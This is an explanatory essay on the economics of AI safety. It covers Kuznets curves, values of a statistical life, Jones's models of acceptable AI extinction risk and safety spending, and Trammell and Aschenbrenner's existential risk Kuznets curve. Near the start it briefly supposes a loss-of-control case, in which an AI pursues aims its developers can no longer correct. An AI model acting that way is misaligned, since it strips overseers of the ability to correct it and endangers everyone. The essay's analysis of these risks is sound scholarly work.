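# Will AI-driven wealth raise public demand for AI safety, or outrun it?

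## The idea that growth pays for safety

Economists have long argued that people become willing to spend more of their income on safety as they grow richer. On this view, pollution, dangerous work and other by-products of industry get worse as a country develops, then improve once its citizens are able and willing to pay for the remedy. Since 2019, a few economists have applied the same reasoning to the gravest dangers of new technology, including artificial intelligence.

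AI safety covers any measure against serious harm from AI. The harm may come from accidents, as when a faulty system gives thousands of patients the wrong dose; from misuse, as when someone uses a system to help make a weapon; or from loss of control, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users can no longer correct.

If AI makes people richer, and richer people insist on safety, then faster AI growth partly offsets the dangers it creates, and slowing it delays that protection. If they don't insist, or insist too late, faster growth adds to the danger. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) explore the first possibility in *Existential Risk and Growth* and conclude that concern for humanity's long-term survival "should typically motivate speeding rather than slowing technological development". Their conclusion rests on an argument with a long history.

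### From inequality to pollution to extinction

The curve behind the argument began as a guess about inequality. Kuznets (1955), in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*, suggested that the gap between rich and poor follows a "long swing", widening while a country moves from farming to industry, holding steady for a while and then narrowing. He dated the widening to roughly 1780 to 1850 in England and 1840 to 1890 in the United States.

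Part of the rise and fall in inequality is arithmetic. Kuznets imagined a country where farming people earn 50 on average and everyone else earns 100, with incomes more unequal in the towns than on the farms. As the farming population shrinks from 80 percent of the total to 50 percent, the gap between the income shares of the richest and poorest fifths widens from 28.3 to 36.0 percentage points. When the farming population reaches 20 percent, the gap has narrowed to 33.8 points. But the poorest fifth's share falls throughout this example, from 9.3 to 4.9 percent, and Kuznets saw no such decline in the records he had, so something else must have raised the incomes of poorer townspeople. One explanation he suggested was that the urban poor in democracies gained political power and won laws against the worst effects of industrialisation. He described the paper as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical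 information and 95 per cent speculation".

Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger applied the curve to pollution in 1991. Until the 1980s, mainstream environmental thought held that environmental damage grows with the size of the economy (Stern, 2015, *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*). On that view, critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement warned that the growth it brought would harm Mexico's environment. Grossman and Krueger compared air pollution in cities around the world with national income per person. Several pollutants peaked at about the income Mexico had already reached, so they argued that further growth would reduce pollution there. Economists now call this rise and fall the environmental Kuznets curve, and the income at which a harm starts to fall its turning point. Grossman and Krueger's follow-up, *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994), put most turning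 points below $8,000 per person.

The World Bank popularized the idea in its *World Development Report 1992*, which argued that "as incomes rise, the demand for improvements in environmental quality will increase", and so will the resources to meet that demand. The economist Wilfred Beckerman went further that year. In a passage that Stern quotes, he called getting rich "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to attain a decent environment.

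The original research on the pollution curve came with warnings. World Bank staff wrote that rising incomes make improvement possible but "do not guarantee it"; without incentives to use scarce resources sparingly, they expected the damage from growth to dominate. Torras and Boyce (1998) quote a similar warning from Grossman and Krueger, who saw "nothing at all inevitable" in the patterns they had found. Grossman and Krueger suggested that the strongest link between income and cleaner air was probably policy, with citizens demanding stricter standards and governments setting and enforcing them. Like Kuznets, they thought the downward half of the curve depended heavily on politics.

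In September 2019, the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner (*Existential risk and growth*, 2019). He suggested that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, might also rise and then fall as economies grow. Humanity could be passing through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but still too poor to spend much on preventing it. In an early version of the paper, he tied the idea to work by the economist Nancy Stokey, who had derived a pollution curve from the way extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. He and Philip Trammell have since rebuilt the model. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the latest version, finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

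### Five links

Applied to AI, the argument is a chain:

1. AI raises people's incomes.
2. Richer people value safety more.
3. They press governments and firms for it.
4. Rules or spending follow.
5. Harm from AI falls.

A break anywhere in it leaves people richer and no safer.

AI could raise average income without raising most people's incomes much. Relying on the average has already led to a mistake about pollution. Some early studies estimated that pollution starts to fall when income reaches roughly the world average, and the World Bank inferred that further growth would soon reduce the damage. But as Stern points out, far more people live below the average than above it, so median income is the better guide. If the gains from AI go mainly to those who own the companies and the computers, most people will have little new reason to demand safety.

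If most people do get richer, economists can measure how much more they value safety by their willingness to pay, the most they would give up for a stated reduction in risk. The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage by which it changes when income rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling income raises willingness to pay by about 41 percent, so people want more safety but would spend a smaller share of their budget on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same doubling nearly triples willingness to pay. Economists call a good with an elasticity above one a luxury, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner sum up their argument as "Safety is a luxury." If the elasticity were close to zero, higher incomes would barely raise demand for safety. They also wouldn't raise it among people who have never heard of the risk or don't believe in it.

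People who want safety may also not press for it. Much of the danger from AI is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. A company that releases a system before testing it properly gets the revenue, while strangers bear part of the risk. A worried buyer can choose a safer car but can't buy a lower chance that someone else's AI system helps to start an epidemic. People can get that kind of safety only by acting together, and each of them has some reason to leave the effort to others. Public pressure also doesn't always build early. Beckerman, in *Economic development and the environment*, a paper for the World Bank, observed that rich countries took effective measures against urban air pollution only when it had become almost intolerable in many cities. The worst AI accidents may give less warning than that pollution, which city dwellers could see and smell.

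Governments then have to act, and they may not. The World Bank staff expected national governments to be reluctant to challenge polluters, who "are likely to be the rich and influential", while the victims are often poor and powerless. They expected even greater obstacles where many countries must agree. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion from 2019, one participant objected that states spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered or left behind, "no matter how high consumption levels are". If that is right, rivalry may still drive a government to race to develop dangerous technology even when its citizens are rich and cautious.

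The formal models mostly leave out these political steps. They assume a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses policy for everyone's benefit. The planner can order whatever safety is worth having without organising a campaign, winning a vote or facing down a lobby. This device is useful to economists because it shows what a society would do if its institutions worked. But a planner's rising willingness to pay for safety is weak evidence about what a legislature will pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, writing that the benefit of faster growth may be "reduced or even overturned" where policy is not optimal.

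Finally, the rules have to lower the harm, and do so in time. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet happened. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90 percent, but the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. Any reduction in pollution is a gain, but a rule that lowers the hazard rate to a new constant level only postpones extinction. Long-run safety requires the rate to keep falling towards zero, and to fall fast enough. A rule can also arrive after the damage is done. According to Stern, Kenneth Arrow and colleagues raised this problem with the pollution curve in 1995, objecting that advice to grow first and clean up later assumes the damage along the way is neither too severe nor irreversible.

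### The hopeful answer and the doubtful one

The hopeful argument is that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. Extra consumption does less for people who already have plenty, just as a second car adds less to someone's life than the first, so they give up less that matters when they spend on safety instead. Their lives are also more pleasant, so they have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage of technology, and that people who expect a rich future have a reason to guard it now. New technology can also protect people directly, as vaccines do against plagues. None of these arguments requires leaders to have a special concern for distant generations.

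In public debate this has become an argument for building AI faster. In *AI acceleration*, the newsletter Faster, Please! presented Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as a reason to manage risks along the way instead of slowing progress, while noting that the Stanford economist Chad Jones takes a different view. But the paper's argument does not support leaving AI unregulated. In its model, growth lowers risk largely because "it hastens the day when regulation is severe". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto might be read as opposing any large sacrifice for safety, and that their paper gives no reasons for such a view.

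Doubters can accept nearly all of this, including that richer people may want more safety and may eventually get it. They worry that in the meantime the hazard may grow faster than incomes, or faster than legislatures can act. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pictured the curve as a "risk mountain". Reaching the far side sooner helps only if people survive the climb, and the participant suspected that with highly capable AI the peak might be too high for the argument to hold. Aschenbrenner's early version also allowed for a worse outcome, in which risk grows so strongly with the size of the economy, and research yields so little, that catastrophe eventually happens no matter how much people spend on safety.

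The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made consumption the source of existential risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, gives the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism because it has technology raise the hazard rate directly. I think it answers the objection as stated.

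They also concede that faster growth could raise or lower the total risk when the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than from living with an existing one.

Doubting that growth will pay for safety also doesn't commit anyone to slower growth. The participant who described the risk mountain thought that most people worried about existential risk were trying to raise the share of resources spent on safety without changing growth. That would lower the mountain's peak without waiting for people to get richer, but people would have to want the spending at today's incomes.

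## Why richer people would give up more for safety

Richer people should be willing to pay more for safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Economists can quantify both effects by calculating how much a year of life is worth in money.

### The price of a year of life

Utility is the benefit people get from consumption, and marginal utility is the benefit of one more dollar. Marginal utility falls as consumption rises, and the curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast. When consumption rises by 1 percent, marginal utility falls by γ percent. At γ = 1, known as log utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of one more dollar. At γ = 2, doubling it cuts that benefit to a quarter.

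In this example, death has a utility of zero, and consumption, c, is measured in units such that a year of life at c = 1 is no better than death. A person with c = 5 consumes five times that minimum. With γ = 2, utility is 1 − 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c². Dividing utility by marginal utility gives the value of a year of life, c(c − 1), or c − 1 times annual consumption. With log utility, the year is worth ln c times annual consumption.

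| | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life at c = 5 | 1.6 times annual consumption | 4 times annual consumption |
| Value of a year of life at c = 10 | 2.3 times annual consumption | 9 times annual consumption |
| Rise in its price when consumption doubles | 2.9-fold | 4.5-fold |

With γ = 2, most of the rise in what people would give up for safety comes from extra consumption mattering less to them. Doubling consumption from 5 to 10 raises the utility of a year only from 0.8 to 0.9, but it cuts marginal utility to a quarter. With log utility, the same doubling raises the utility of a year by 43 percent and halves marginal utility.

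In both cases, richer people would spend more dollars on safety and a larger share of their budget. To remove a 1 percent chance of losing the coming year, a person with γ = 2 would pay about 4 percent of annual consumption at c = 5 and about 9 percent at c = 10. With log utility, the share would rise only from 1.6 to 2.3 percent.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption of $40,000. With γ = 2, that value implies that life stops being worth living when consumption falls to about $5,700 a year. With log utility, the threshold is about $100. The $5,700 figure can't be right for the world's poor, many of whom live on less and plainly want to go on living. The formula is more useful for asking what happens when people who are already comfortable become richer.

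### What wages and surveys show

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, and it equals what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. US agencies use a figure of roughly this size when they evaluate safety rules.

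Many estimates come from wages. Employers usually have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so economists compare the pay of similar workers in industries with different death rates and treat the pay gap as the price of the risk.

Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the value of a statistical life in the United States at five dates by matching census records with deaths in each industry. Among full-time male workers aged 18 to 45, the extra pay for a given risk grew even as jobs became safer. The value of a statistical life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Compared with national income per person, that is an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7, which would make safety a luxury good. But the estimate rests on only five dates, and the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.5 runs from 0.9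 to 2.1. Americans were also living longer and healthier lives by 1980, which Costa and Kahn expected to raise the value of life regardless of income.

In *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) estimate that the elasticity in Taiwan was between 0.65 and 0.91. Simply comparing growth rates suggests a much stronger effect, with an elasticity between two and five. Between 1982 and 1997 the value of a statistical life there rose fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and national income per person by about two and a half times. But the value a worker appears to put on life depends partly on which job the worker chose, and the jobs on offer were changing as Taiwan grew. Hammitt, Liu and Liu corrected for this by estimating each worker's trade-off between pay and risk and then relating it to household income. They warn that Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same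 weakness as the simple comparison.

Comparisons across many studies also give lower figures. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) pooled 953 estimates from 68 wage studies. It found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 elsewhere, largely because the elasticity is higher where incomes are lower. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people directly what they would pay for safety, and found similar elasticities of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

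The largest review so far, the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025), covers 277 studies from 49 countries. Its chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to assume an elasticity of 1, which means that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. It also advises them to test their results with 0.5 when they adapt figures for individual rich countries, and with 1.5 for poorer ones.

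An elasticity as low as 0.5 can't hold at every income. It would imply that the life of someone earning about $850 a year, a hundredth of the average American income, is worth a tenth of the American figure. That is $1 million, or more than a thousand years of that person's income. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, call such results "nonsensical". So the elasticity probably falls as people get richer. That weakens the argument about AI, which relies on people in rich countries wanting much more safety as they become richer still.

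There is some reason to doubt all the wage figures. More productive workers can often get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which hides part of the extra pay for risk. Some of the extra pay in dangerous jobs also compensates for the risk of injury rather than death. When Costa and Kahn allowed for injuries, their 1980 estimate fell by about a quarter. Publication habits also distort the record. In Viscusi and Masterman's sample, the average value of life is $15.6 million outside the United States and $13.0 million inside it, although incomes in the foreign studies are about 30 percent lower. They attribute this to researchers abroad treating American results as a guide to what is plausible. Lavetti (2023), surveying the method in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, writes of "persistent credibility challenges".

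The measured elasticities also fit badly with the worked example. In that model, the elasticity is γ + 1/v, where v is the number of years' consumption that a year of life is worth. If v is six, the elasticity is about 1.2 with log utility (γ = 1) and 2.2 with γ = 2. No γ of 1 or more can produce an elasticity of 0.6. Hammitt and colleagues note that the elasticity can fall below γ when people can change how much they work, which might explain the mismatch. For now, the evidence gives good reason to expect richer people to pay more dollars for safety, but much weaker reason to expect people in rich countries to spend a growing share of their income on it.

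### How big a gamble on AI?

Jones used the value of life to ask how large a risk of extinction people should accept for the growth AI might bring. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, and each year carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worth the risk as long as the 10 percent gain outweighs the 1 percent chance of losing everything, which is the case until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

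In the model, a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, and society stops developing AI once that ratio reaches ten. With log utility (γ = 1), consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time adds up to about one in three. With γ = 2, meaning that the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent. Society then stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it accepts about 2 percent.

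Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up", and changing them can change the answer abruptly. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, society should never start, even with log utility.

In the same model, wealth makes people much more cautious about AI only if their marginal utility falls quickly as consumption rises. Suppose everyone's consumption had doubled before the choice arose. With γ = 2, a year of life would be worth 13 times annual consumption, and people would refuse the gamble outright. With log utility, it would be worth only 6.7 times annual consumption, and they would still accept a 28 percent chance of extinction.

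This also implies that people at different incomes will disagree about how much risk to accept, because poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to take risks. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones added that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

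Medical progress changes these results more than money does. In a fuller version of the model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The largest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. Infinite consumption would raise those limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 percent, because at these values of γ utility has a ceiling, and Americans are already close to it. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent.

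Extra years of life don't run into that ceiling. Extinction and medicine both change how long people live, so people can weigh one directly against the other. In Jones's example, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and many people would risk a good deal for that. This complicates the argument that wealth makes people more cautious. As people get richer and value their lives more, they have more reason to fear extinction but also more reason to want cures quickly, so a rich public might press for faster AI.

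This comparison is between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if the risk can fall in the meantime. On his figures, an extra 0.5 percent of the population dies each year without the medical gains. Leaving aside the lost consumption, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than his model allows.

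Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far stricter limit. Their main case assumes that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, that γ is 1.5 and that the discount rate is 3 percent. A social planner should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With log utility, the limit is 45 percent.

The 0.28 percent figure depends on valuing life very highly. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life stops being worth living. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Using Jones's figure in the same formula raises the acceptable risk to about 16 percent, so the 0.28 percent is poor evidence of how much risk people would tolerate.

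Growiec and Prettner's estimates of willingness to pay are more robust. They calculate that if AI is coming anyway, with a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk, even with log utility. This is less extreme than it sounds, because when consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing seven-eighths of it puts people only about seven years behind where they would have been. The result also depends much less on the value placed on life. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the planner would still give up about 80 percent.

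### How much to spend

In practice, money would remove only part of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out how much a society should spend in that case, counting only the lives of people already alive. At the best level of spending:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, and he takes the risk to be 1 percent over the next two decades. If the remaining life of an average American is valued at $10 million, it is worth about 180 times annual consumption per person. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

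Income affects this sum through the value of life, so the disputed elasticity matters again. If incomes double while effectiveness and risk stay the same, an elasticity of 1.5 raises the 180 to about 255 and the right share of the economy to spend on safety to about 2.5 percent. An elasticity of 0.5 lowers the 180 to about 127 and the share to 1.3 percent, though total spending still rises because the economy is twice as large.

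Jones's full model gives much larger figures. In the baseline, there is a single 1 percent risk of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them.

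Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. In Jones's approximation, this happens when the product of three numbers is less than one: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if only a tenth of the risk were removable instead of half, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1 percent.

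So the case for heavy spending depends on whether the money can reduce the risk. Jones assumes how effective the spending would be, and he has no record of past spending on extinction risk from which to estimate it. If researchers don't know how to make advanced AI safer, a rich society could be willing to pay a great deal for safety and still have little reason to spend the money.

Jones uses Covid-19 as a real-life benchmark. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and Americans cut their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4 percent of GDP. He argues that if a 0.3 percent risk justified that, a larger risk from AI could justify a comparable effort. He admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that avoiding a mortality risk of 0.44 percent would have been worth 28 percent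 of GDP.

The response to Covid shows that people in a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid death. But Covid was already killing people they knew or had heard about, and they could protect themselves by staying at home. Someone who worries about AI has no similar way to protect themselves from extinction.

### Knowing the odds

These calculations show what a well-informed person should be willing to pay. Voters may ask for much less, or for something else, if they misjudge the danger.

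The wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are, which is reasonable where accidents happen every year. In Taiwan, an industry's deaths over the previous two years accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in its death rate. Hammitt and colleagues found about the same value of life whether they used the actual risk or the risk a worker could have predicted from those records.

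Nobody can learn the odds of extinction that way, and even AI researchers' estimates depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was either 5 or 10 percent.

People often misjudge even familiar dangers. They tend to overestimate rare, dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate common, quiet ones, such as diabetes, because they judge risk partly by how easily examples come to mind. There are no real examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, so some people may picture it vividly and overestimate the risk, while others may dismiss it.

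Underestimating a risk can easily outweigh the effect of wealth. In the worked example with γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life, relative to consumption, from 4 to 9, which is not enough to offset thinking a risk is a tenth of its true size. In Jones's baseline, someone who believes the risk is 1 percent should want to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on reducing it, while someone who believes it is 0.1 percent should want to spend nothing.

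## A model in which catastrophic risk rises and then falls

Jones calculated how much risk a society should accept, and how much it should spend on safety, at a single point in time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked what happens over centuries, as technology makes people richer and gives them more ways to destroy themselves. In their model, the hazard rate rises for a long time, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though each advance in technology would make the world more dangerous if nobody responded. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve.

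The case for reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether the risk will eventually fall. If it were the same in every century, eliminating this century's risk would add one century to humanity's expected future, whether that risk was 1 percent or 50 percent, because the next century would be just as dangerous. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that under a range of assumptions high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. The case is much stronger if the danger is temporary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner remarked in a 2025 talk that people had defended the belief that it is temporary "surprisingly little", and their model gives an economic reason for that belief.

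### The assumptions

The level of technology, A, is the most that people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety. It grows at a steady rate, g. A social planner decides what share of this to keep, x, so actual consumption is A times x. If x is 0.9, society gives up a tenth of what it could have had, perhaps by banning a profitable but risky process or by paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is:

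hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α measures how dangerous progress is. If technology advances by 1 percent and x stays the same, the hazard rate rises by about α percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make α positive to find out whether a society can survive when technology keeps adding to the danger.

The exponent β measures how effectively giving up consumption reduces the hazard. In the model, β is greater than 1, so safety efforts have diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up half of possible consumption removes three-quarters of the hazard. Giving up half of the remaining consumption removes only another 19 percent of the original hazard.

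The rest of the model's results depend on β being greater than α. Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles. If people keep consuming the same share of what they could, the hazard doubles too. But they could hold consumption at its old level and put all the new output into safety. That would halve x, cutting the hazard to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, which is half its level before the advance. When β is greater than α, progress therefore always lets society become safer without consuming less. If β equalled α, the same policy would only hold the hazard constant. If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even under that policy, and society could prevent the rise only by cutting consumption towards zero as technology advanced.

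Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the assumption that β exceeds α by pointing out that otherwise civilisation is lost however fast the economy grows. That is a good reason to study the hopeful case, but it isn't evidence that AI fits it. If AI raised the hazard by 5 percent for every 1 percent it added to possible consumption, α would be 5, and each 1 percent sacrifice of consumption would have to cut the hazard by more than 5 percent for the assumption to hold. The model also keeps both exponents constant, so it can't represent a new technology that is much harder to control than the old ones.

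The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future. In the main example, the discount rate is 2 percent a year, so the planner gives the welfare of people two centuries from now about a fiftieth of the weight it gives to welfare today.

### Why caution comes late

At first the planner gives up no consumption, so x stays at 1. Giving up 1 percent would cut the hazard rate by about β percent, but that is worth little while the hazard is low and the future looks poor. The loss would also hurt more because people have little to consume. As technology advances, the hazard rises, the future becomes more valuable and giving up consumption hurts less. Eventually the benefit matches the loss, and x begins to fall.

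From then on, the planner keeps the two equal:

value of 1 percent more consumption = value of a β percent cut in the hazard rate

The right-hand side depends on the hazard rate and on the value of the future, which is the total discounted utility people can expect from now on. So as people get richer, the hazard rate must follow the value of consumption divided by the value of the future. Its path depends on γ, the curvature of utility.

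With γ = 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the value of a further 1 percent increase. Utility has a ceiling at that curvature, so the value of the future levels off, and the hazard rate also has to halve with each quadrupling of consumption. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, and the cumulative risk over all time is finite.

With γ = 1, the value of 1 percent more consumption never changes, while the value of the future grows only by a steady amount each year. The hazard rate falls, but too slowly for people to have any chance of surviving forever. With the other values from the paper's simulation, they would eventually have about a 10 percent chance of surviving each tenfold stretch of time, such as the one from year 100,000 to year 1,000,000. With γ below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of consumption, so the hazard rate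 settles at a constant level, which is 0.5 percent a year when γ = 0.5.

Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic studies that estimate it to be above 1. But wage studies of safety find elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 in rich countries, which, taken at face value, would imply a γ below 1 and make catastrophe certain in this model. The wage studies are too unreliable to establish this, but there is still little evidence from people's actual choices about safety that γ is greater than 1.

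The argument also applies only to disasters that end everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that when a disaster amounts to losing a fixed share of consumption, the share people would give up to prevent it doesn't depend on their income. So the model is no reason to expect richer people to spend a larger share of their income on preventing an AI disaster that would leave them alive but poorer.

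### The simulation

The example uses γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, with growth and the discount rate both at 2 percent a year. Year 0 can stand for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which makes year 75 the present. The hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work. It rises to nearly 0.18 percent around year 100 and then falls. The probability of long-run survival from today onward is about 65 percent.

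Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the model's values partly "for clarity in illustration", so that the hazard would begin to fall at about year 100, which means the date of the peak is not a prediction.

After its peak, the hazard rate falls slowly, by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run. The paper's equations imply that it does not return to its present level until about 130 years from now. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. By year 200 the planner gives up about 70 percent of what people could consume, and by year 400 about 97 percent. People still consume roughly 16 times as much in year 400 as they do today, because technology grows faster than the share they consume shrinks.

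Yet today the planner gives up nothing for safety. In year 75, the loss from a 1 percent sacrifice would be about twice the value of the safety gained. This seems at odds with Jones's calculation that a society should probably be spending several percent of GDP on it already. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it "potentially unappealing" that the hazard rises only while people do nothing about it. They say that if the first small sacrifices were extremely effective, the planner would begin at once, and the hazard could rise for a while even as efforts to contain it grew. The long-run result would be the same.

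The 65 percent probability of long-run survival is sensitive to how well safety efforts work. If β is 1.2 instead of 2, which is still well above α, the hazard peaks later and higher and then falls by only about 0.12 percent a year. The probability of survival drops to about 14 percent.

### What faster growth does

A society that keeps advancing passes through every level of technology. Its risk at each level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it spends there, so faster growth reduces the risk at every level. This holds even without a planner, as long as the hazard eventually falls towards zero by itself. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain however fast the society grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that without policy, speeding up would be an act of "blind hope".

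The hazard can fall because the planner is more cautious at later levels, when society is richer, and faster growth brings those levels forward. The planner may also tighten safety policy before the extra wealth arrives, since expected growth gives people more to lose.

In the paper's example, technology jumps ahead today by ten years' worth of growth, or about 22 percent. Society skips ten years of risk at a little over 0.1 percent a year, which raises its probability of survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent. None of this gain comes from extra caution, because the planner is not yet giving up anything for safety, either just before the jump or just after it.

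People alive at the time of the jump would be in more danger. The hazard rate rises by 22 percent at once and peaks ten years sooner. With the paper's parameter values, the chance of catastrophe within 25 years goes up from 3.4 percent to about 4 percent. The chance of catastrophe by any given date stays higher than it would have been without the jump for roughly a century, and is lower after that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged in their talk that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual picture, in which people who worry about distant generations want to slow down and everyone else wants to speed up. A public that demanded safety for itself and its children could therefore reasonably oppose acceleration, even though it lowers long-run risk in the model.

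Stopping technological growth altogether is eventually fatal in this model, because the hazard rate then stays constant forever. The paper gives the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong. Slow growth can also be fatal. With the simulation's values, if technology grew in proportion to a power of time instead of exponentially, long-run survival would be possible only if that power exceeded five.

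If γ is below 1, the advice changes, because catastrophe is certain whether or not growth continues and the choice affects only how long civilisation lasts. A society that stopped growing at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year could expect to last 1,000 years. With γ = 0.5, one that kept growing would eventually reach a rate of 0.5 percent and could expect to last 200 years from then on.

### When development itself is the danger

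All these results concern state risk, which comes from living with a technology that exists, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer people wait without a defence. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from developing something new, such as an AI system that will have immediate, unpredictable effects when it is switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

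Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk by letting the hazard rate also depend on the pace of development, raised to a power they call ζ. If the pace doubles and policy stays the same, society spends half as long at each level of technology. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate doubles, so the risk of passing through each level doesn't change. If ζ is 2, the hazard rate quadruples and the risk doubles. If ζ is 0.5, the hazard rate rises by 41 percent and the risk falls by 29 percent. Jones's model of AI risk in effect sets ζ at 1, so the risk depends on the level of technology society reaches, regardless of how fast it gets there.

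Acceleration looks better with a planner, who responds to a faster pace of dangerous work with more safety effort. Once the planner has begun to make sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Until then the limit is still 1, and in the simulation the sacrifices don't begin for another 25 years. So if rushing makes development even slightly more dangerous than doing the same work in sequence, accelerating today adds to transition risk.

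The generous limit also relies on one safety effort covering many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area, so guarding against two risky experiments costs no more than guarding against one. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The authors acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this saving, and say that the model is "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk. This is a large gap, because much of the concern about AI is about transition risk.

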